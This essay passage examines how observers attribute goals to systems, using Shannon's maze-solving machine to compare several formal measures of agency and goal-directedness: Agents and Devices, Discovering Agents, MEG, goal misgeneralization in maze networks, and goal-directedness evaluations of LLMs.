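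Neither account works, so viewers will probably look for another. They might say that the finger is patrolling the four squares, which would make each square a goal in turn, or that it is stuck. Heider and Simmel's film suggests that the choice will depend on what came before. Their viewers interpreted one entry into the house as hiding and another as pursuit because of the surrounding events. A person who sees only the loop has no reason to think that the finger is trying to reach anything outside it, and will probably be more inclined to say that it is patrolling or is just a machine going round. A person who has already watched it find the goal will probably say that it is still trying to get there and can't.

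Shannon's audience in New York had seen the machine find its goal before he trapped it, so on this account they were in the best position to see its circling as a failure. That may be part of why a word like "neurosis" came so easily.

### Would explaining the relays change anything?

A viewer who knows the machine's rules can predict its moves better than one who treats it as a planner or a random walker. If people choose whichever account predicts best, they should talk less about goals after the relays are explained to them. The drop should be largest when the mouse is caught in the loop, where assuming a goal predicts its moves badly, and smallest on the second run, where that assumption predicts them well.

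Baker and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Heberlein and Adolphs as evidence that films of moving shapes give adults an impression of mental states even when they are told not to interpret the films that way. If so, the impression may be like a visual illusion, which persists after the viewer has measured the lines. But an instruction to avoid mental language doesn't give people another explanation for the movement, whereas the wiring of Shannon's machine provides a complete one.

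A better way to settle this would be to stop the film in the middle of the loop and ask viewers where the finger will go next. Asking them to describe what they saw would not be enough, because an engineer who knows every relay can still say that the finger is looking for the goal. A viewer who predicts its moves by assuming it wants to reach G should expect it to try H after a lap or two. One who expects another lap is already relying on the stored directions, even if he describes the finger as wanting G.

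## Tests that change the task or look inside the machine

A viewer's guess about the finger's next square is evidence about the viewer as well as the machine. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a wall, the goal or the memory and checking which changes affect the machine's behaviour. Shannon's rules are complete enough for them to work out the results by hand.

### Five changes to a machine that has learned

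Take the six-square maze once more, after one run from d to the goal at c:

```
a — b — c
|   |
d   e — f
```

The relays now store north at d and e, east at a and b, and west at f. Square c still has north stored from earlier, because the finger has not left it. Each row of the table shows one change to this machine, with the finger put back at d.

| Change | Next run from d | Run after that |
|---|---|---|
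| None | 3 moves | 3 moves |
| Move the wire between c and f to between b and c | 27 moves | 5 moves |
| Move the goal to f | 30 moves | 4 moves |
| Remove the goal | Never ends | None |
| Change b's memory from east to south | 25 moves | 3 moves |
| Switch the power off and on | 7 moves, or 3 | 3 moves |

Moving the wire turns the maze into a single corridor that runs through d, a, b, e, f and c. The finger reaches b on its second move, hits walls to the east and north, and goes back west to a. Square b now stores west and a still stores east, so the finger moves back and forth between them. After move 24, when the finger is at b, the step counter restores exploration. The finger then makes a quarter-turn from west to south and runs through e and f to the goal. A machine that had learned nothing, with all its memories set to north, would have gone straight to the goal in five moves. The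 directions stored at d and a are still correct and survive, as the company's text on *1952* said they would, but they also help to trap the finger.

When Shannon moves the goal to f, the finger goes to the goal's old place at c and starts searching again only when the step counter runs out. Even a goal on the learned route can take many moves to find. If he moves the goal to a, a finger starting from d touches it on the first move. But from b, right next to a, the finger follows its stored direction east to c and reaches a only on move 25.

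With no goal, the finger visits the empty square c eleven times in 24 moves. It then repeats its ten-move tour of the maze endlessly. If Shannon puts the metal back at c while it does this, the finger will touch it within ten moves.

Changing the direction stored at b to south sends the finger to e, where the stored direction sends it back to b. The finger moves back and forth between b and e until the counter acts, then leaves b to the east and reaches the goal. This exit also restores b's original stored direction. If b stores west or north instead, the run takes 29 moves.

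Switching off the power erases the machine's record of the maze, so it has to search again. From d, the length of the search depends only on the direction left stored at b. The search takes three moves if that direction happens to be south and seven otherwise. Exploration begins a quarter-turn past the stored direction, so south at b sends a searching machine straight to the goal, but it adds 22 moves to the run of a machine that has learned the maze.

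### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's contrast between explanations into a calculation. They compare two ways of predicting a system's moves. A device description maps what the system senses directly to its next move. An agent description supposes that the system has a goal and usually takes the best step towards it. If the observer starts undecided, then

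P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

where M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, give to the observed moves, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. Each device's move depended on the previous move and the contents of the cell ahead, which allows 4²⁴ different fixed rules. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better explanation.

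| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A triangle that headed for one balloon and then went to another scored 64.5 as a device and 92.1 as an agent with a fixed goal. When the agent descriptions allowed the goal to change occasionally, its score as an agent fell to 30.3. Whether something is classed as an agent therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer has considered.

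The same formulas produce opposite results for Shannon's machine. On the learned run from d to c, each of the three moves occurs in a situation that is new to the device descriptions, so they assign each move a probability of 1/4 and the whole run a probability of 1/64. If c is the only candidate goal, the agent descriptions assign the run a probability of 1/4, since Orseau and colleagues treat every error rate as equally likely beforehand. The run therefore favours an agent by 16 to 1.

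In the other maze, Shannon blocks the learned route and the finger circles through four squares. Over six laps, excluding the collision with the new wall, treating the machine as a device scores 18.7 and treating it as an agent seeking the goal scores 35.4. The lower score is better, and the difference favors the device explanation by about 17 million to 1, although the relays are following the same goal strategy as on a successful run.

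An observer who knows the wiring can also reach the opposite conclusion about the successful run. Suppose she knows the stored directions and gives Shannon's actual rules half the weight among her device descriptions. Those rules predict all three moves with certainty, so the device explanation is now favored by about 2 to 1. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer in this way and call their probability subjective. It is a good measure of how useful goal talk is to a particular observer, but it can't settle an argument between observers who know different things.

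### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that a test for agency must change the system's environment. Its example is a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly, which could pass for an agent if an observer saw only what it did. Roughly, the paper counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. The rock fails this test because it would not change shape to fit a wider pipe.

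Their standard example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, these two figures swap, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn about the change should start choosing left.

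Call the mouse's choice D and its success in getting the cheese U, and let D̃ and Ũ stand for the rules that govern them. The experimenter holds every other rule fixed and checks whether

P(D̃ | do(Ũ = u)) ≠ P(D̃ | do(Ũ = u′))

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the rule instead of waiting for it to vary. For U to count as something the mouse pursues for its own sake, two conditions must hold. D̃ must still respond to Ũ after the experimenter has cut off everything that U affects, and it must stop responding if D no longer affects anything. The ice fails as a goal by this method. If the mouse's position made no difference to whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position is only a means.

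Whether Shannon's machine adapts depends on how long the experimenter waits. For the first few moves after he moves the goal to f, the stored directions don't reflect the change. If he leaves the goal there, the 30-move run rewrites the directions at b and e, and the finger then goes from d to f in four moves. Moving the wire has a similar delayed effect. Kenton and colleagues say a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching a heater the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. A thermostat and its designers together would be an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently for such a heater. Shannon's machine does better than the thermostat because it can rewrite its policy without Shannon's help.

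But Shannon's machine probably fails the condition about actions that have no effect. If somebody disconnected the motors and carried the finger round a fixed tour, the relays' choices would no longer matter, and an agent of the kind Kenton and colleagues describe would have no reason to choose differently because of where the goal was. In Shannon's machine, touching the goal would still change the strategy. The two strategies store different directions, so the memory would still depend on the goal's position. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their method identifies agents correctly also assumes that agents choose the best policy available, and Shannon's machine often takes a longer route than necessary.

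### A number for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a verdict. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal, compared with guessing at random. The definition is

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log π*(D) − log(1/n) ) ]

where D is a choice among *n* options, the sum runs over all the choices, and E averages over what the system actually does. π* ranges over policies that pursue the goal with some degree of reliability and are otherwise as random as possible. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, entropy being a measure of randomness.

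A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19. One that always does so scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the maximum for a single choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a windswept grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge. The score fell towards zero as they made a good policy more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area from one square to four in each direction, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for the goal.

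Square b of Shannon's maze, which has three exits, illustrates the measure. We can define the value of each exit as minus the number of moves left to the goal after the mouse takes it.

| Behaviour at b | Goal | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves once to the south and once to the east (first run) | c | 0.06 |
| Always leaves to the east (learned runs) | c | 1.10 |
| Always leaves to the east | f | 0.41 |

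The last score looks too high for a machine that is going the wrong way. It is high because consistently taking one of the worst exits is also easier to predict than random movement, and this predictability raises the basic score. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that adds a minus sign for policies that do worse than random, which would make the score −0.41.

A more serious difficulty is that the score depends on which outcomes the investigator considers. Any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score if its supposed goal is to perform the actions it performs. The finger's loop would then count as perfectly goal-directed towards going round. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the list of outcomes, but the investigator still has to choose what to include. They also point out that the score covers only the conditions in which the system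 was observed, so two goals that coincide in those conditions can receive the same score.

### Networks that look for cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an artificial neural network to move a mouse through randomly generated mazes and rewarded it for reaching a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right-hand corner, so the goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the corner coincided. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner.

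Every successful training run fitted both "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner", and only moving the cheese could distinguish them. Shannon's finger also goes to the old place after he moves the goal, but it follows stored directions, which lead there only while the walls on the way stay where they were. The network could reach the corner in new mazes with different walls. Shannon's machine eventually starts a new search and changes its memory, whereas the network had finished its training, so missing the cheese changed nothing in it.

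Turner and colleagues then looked inside a related network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). During training, the cheese had appeared at varying places within a five-by-five area at the upper right of the maze. When the cheese was outside that area, the mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and to the upper-right corner in others. The researchers found eleven channels, or sets of internal values laid out like a map of the maze, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. By editing these values without moving the cheese, they could steer the mouse towards places they chose, though not reliably everywhere.

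Nobody could do this to Shannon's machine, because no relay stores the position of its goal. To send the finger to f from every square, somebody would have to work out the new routes himself, then change b to south and e to east. In the network, the experimenters changed only where the cheese appeared to be, and the rest of the network produced the moves. This is good evidence that the network represented the cheese and used that representation to choose its route. The mixed results count against treating the cheese as the network's only goal, since it still tended to head for the corner.

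*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent by combining changes to its grid world with probes, which are simple models used to look for information in a network's internal activity. Reading a goal from internal activity in this way is weaker evidence than changing behaviour by editing that activity. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult and with tasks that required intermediate goals. Its behaviour was affected by harder tasks and by objects that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task.

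A probe would work on Shannon's relays too. After a successful run, anyone with the list of stored directions can usually find the goal by following them from square to square until they meet, though this fails if the direction left over at the goal happens to point back along the route. But the machine has no circuit that does this, and it never uses the goal's position to choose a move. A memory can therefore contain information that is easy to recover but that the system doesn't act on.

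### Ability and effort

A system may also miss its goal because it lacks the ability to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from goal-directedness, which they define as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

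where R is the system's average score on the task, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the best score that its abilities allow. A system that makes full use of weak abilities can still score 1.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five simulated blocks, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block's height had a typical error of 10 percent, so a careful model would measure several times and average. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate a single block's height, then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it were equally accurate in the larger task.

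Most models fell short of this, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full marks. Instructions that encouraged the models helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the method of testing the parts of a task separately still applies.

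If the score in this formula is minus the number of moves, Shannon's machine has a goal-directedness of 1 when the goal is at c. The learned run takes 3 moves, the fewest possible, while a finger that chose its exits at random would take 13 on average. With the goal at f, the machine takes 30 moves, while random movement takes 20 on average. But the same relays, with the same stored directions, would get the finger there in 4 moves if Shannon switched them to exploration at the start. If that counts as an ability the machine has, its goal-directedness is (−30 + 20) / (−4 + 20), or about −0.6, which is worse than chance.

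This calculation depends heavily on what counts as an "ability". The machine cannot choose to explore until the step counter allows it, so a defender could say that it lacks the ability to reach f in 4 moves and is doing its best. It is more reasonable to assume that the language models have the relevant ability, because in the tower task they are free to take the measurements they took when estimating a single block.

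### What the measurements leave open

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes MacDermott and colleagues' definition and argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It says that approaches that look for goals inside a system also have trouble, because they still need a way to decide which internal states count as goals. The results for Shannon's machine support part of this argument, since the machine's score changes with the list of possible goals, the observer's knowledge of the wiring and the abilities an investigator attributes to it.

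But the tests depend only partly on opinion. Two people who disagree about whether the machine has a goal will both find that the finger goes to c after Shannon moves the metal to f, and to f on the next run. They will get the same score once they agree on the candidate goals, the starting squares and the number of runs. The tests show whether the finger's next move follows the metal or the stored directions, and how many moves pass before the stored directions change.

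These formulas don't settle how quickly a system must respond to count as having a goal. A man whose café has moved may also go to the old address first, so a single trip to the old square is poor evidence that the machine has no goal. Eleven trips in 24 moves are much harder to reconcile with having a goal, but none of the formulas sets a limit on the number of trips.
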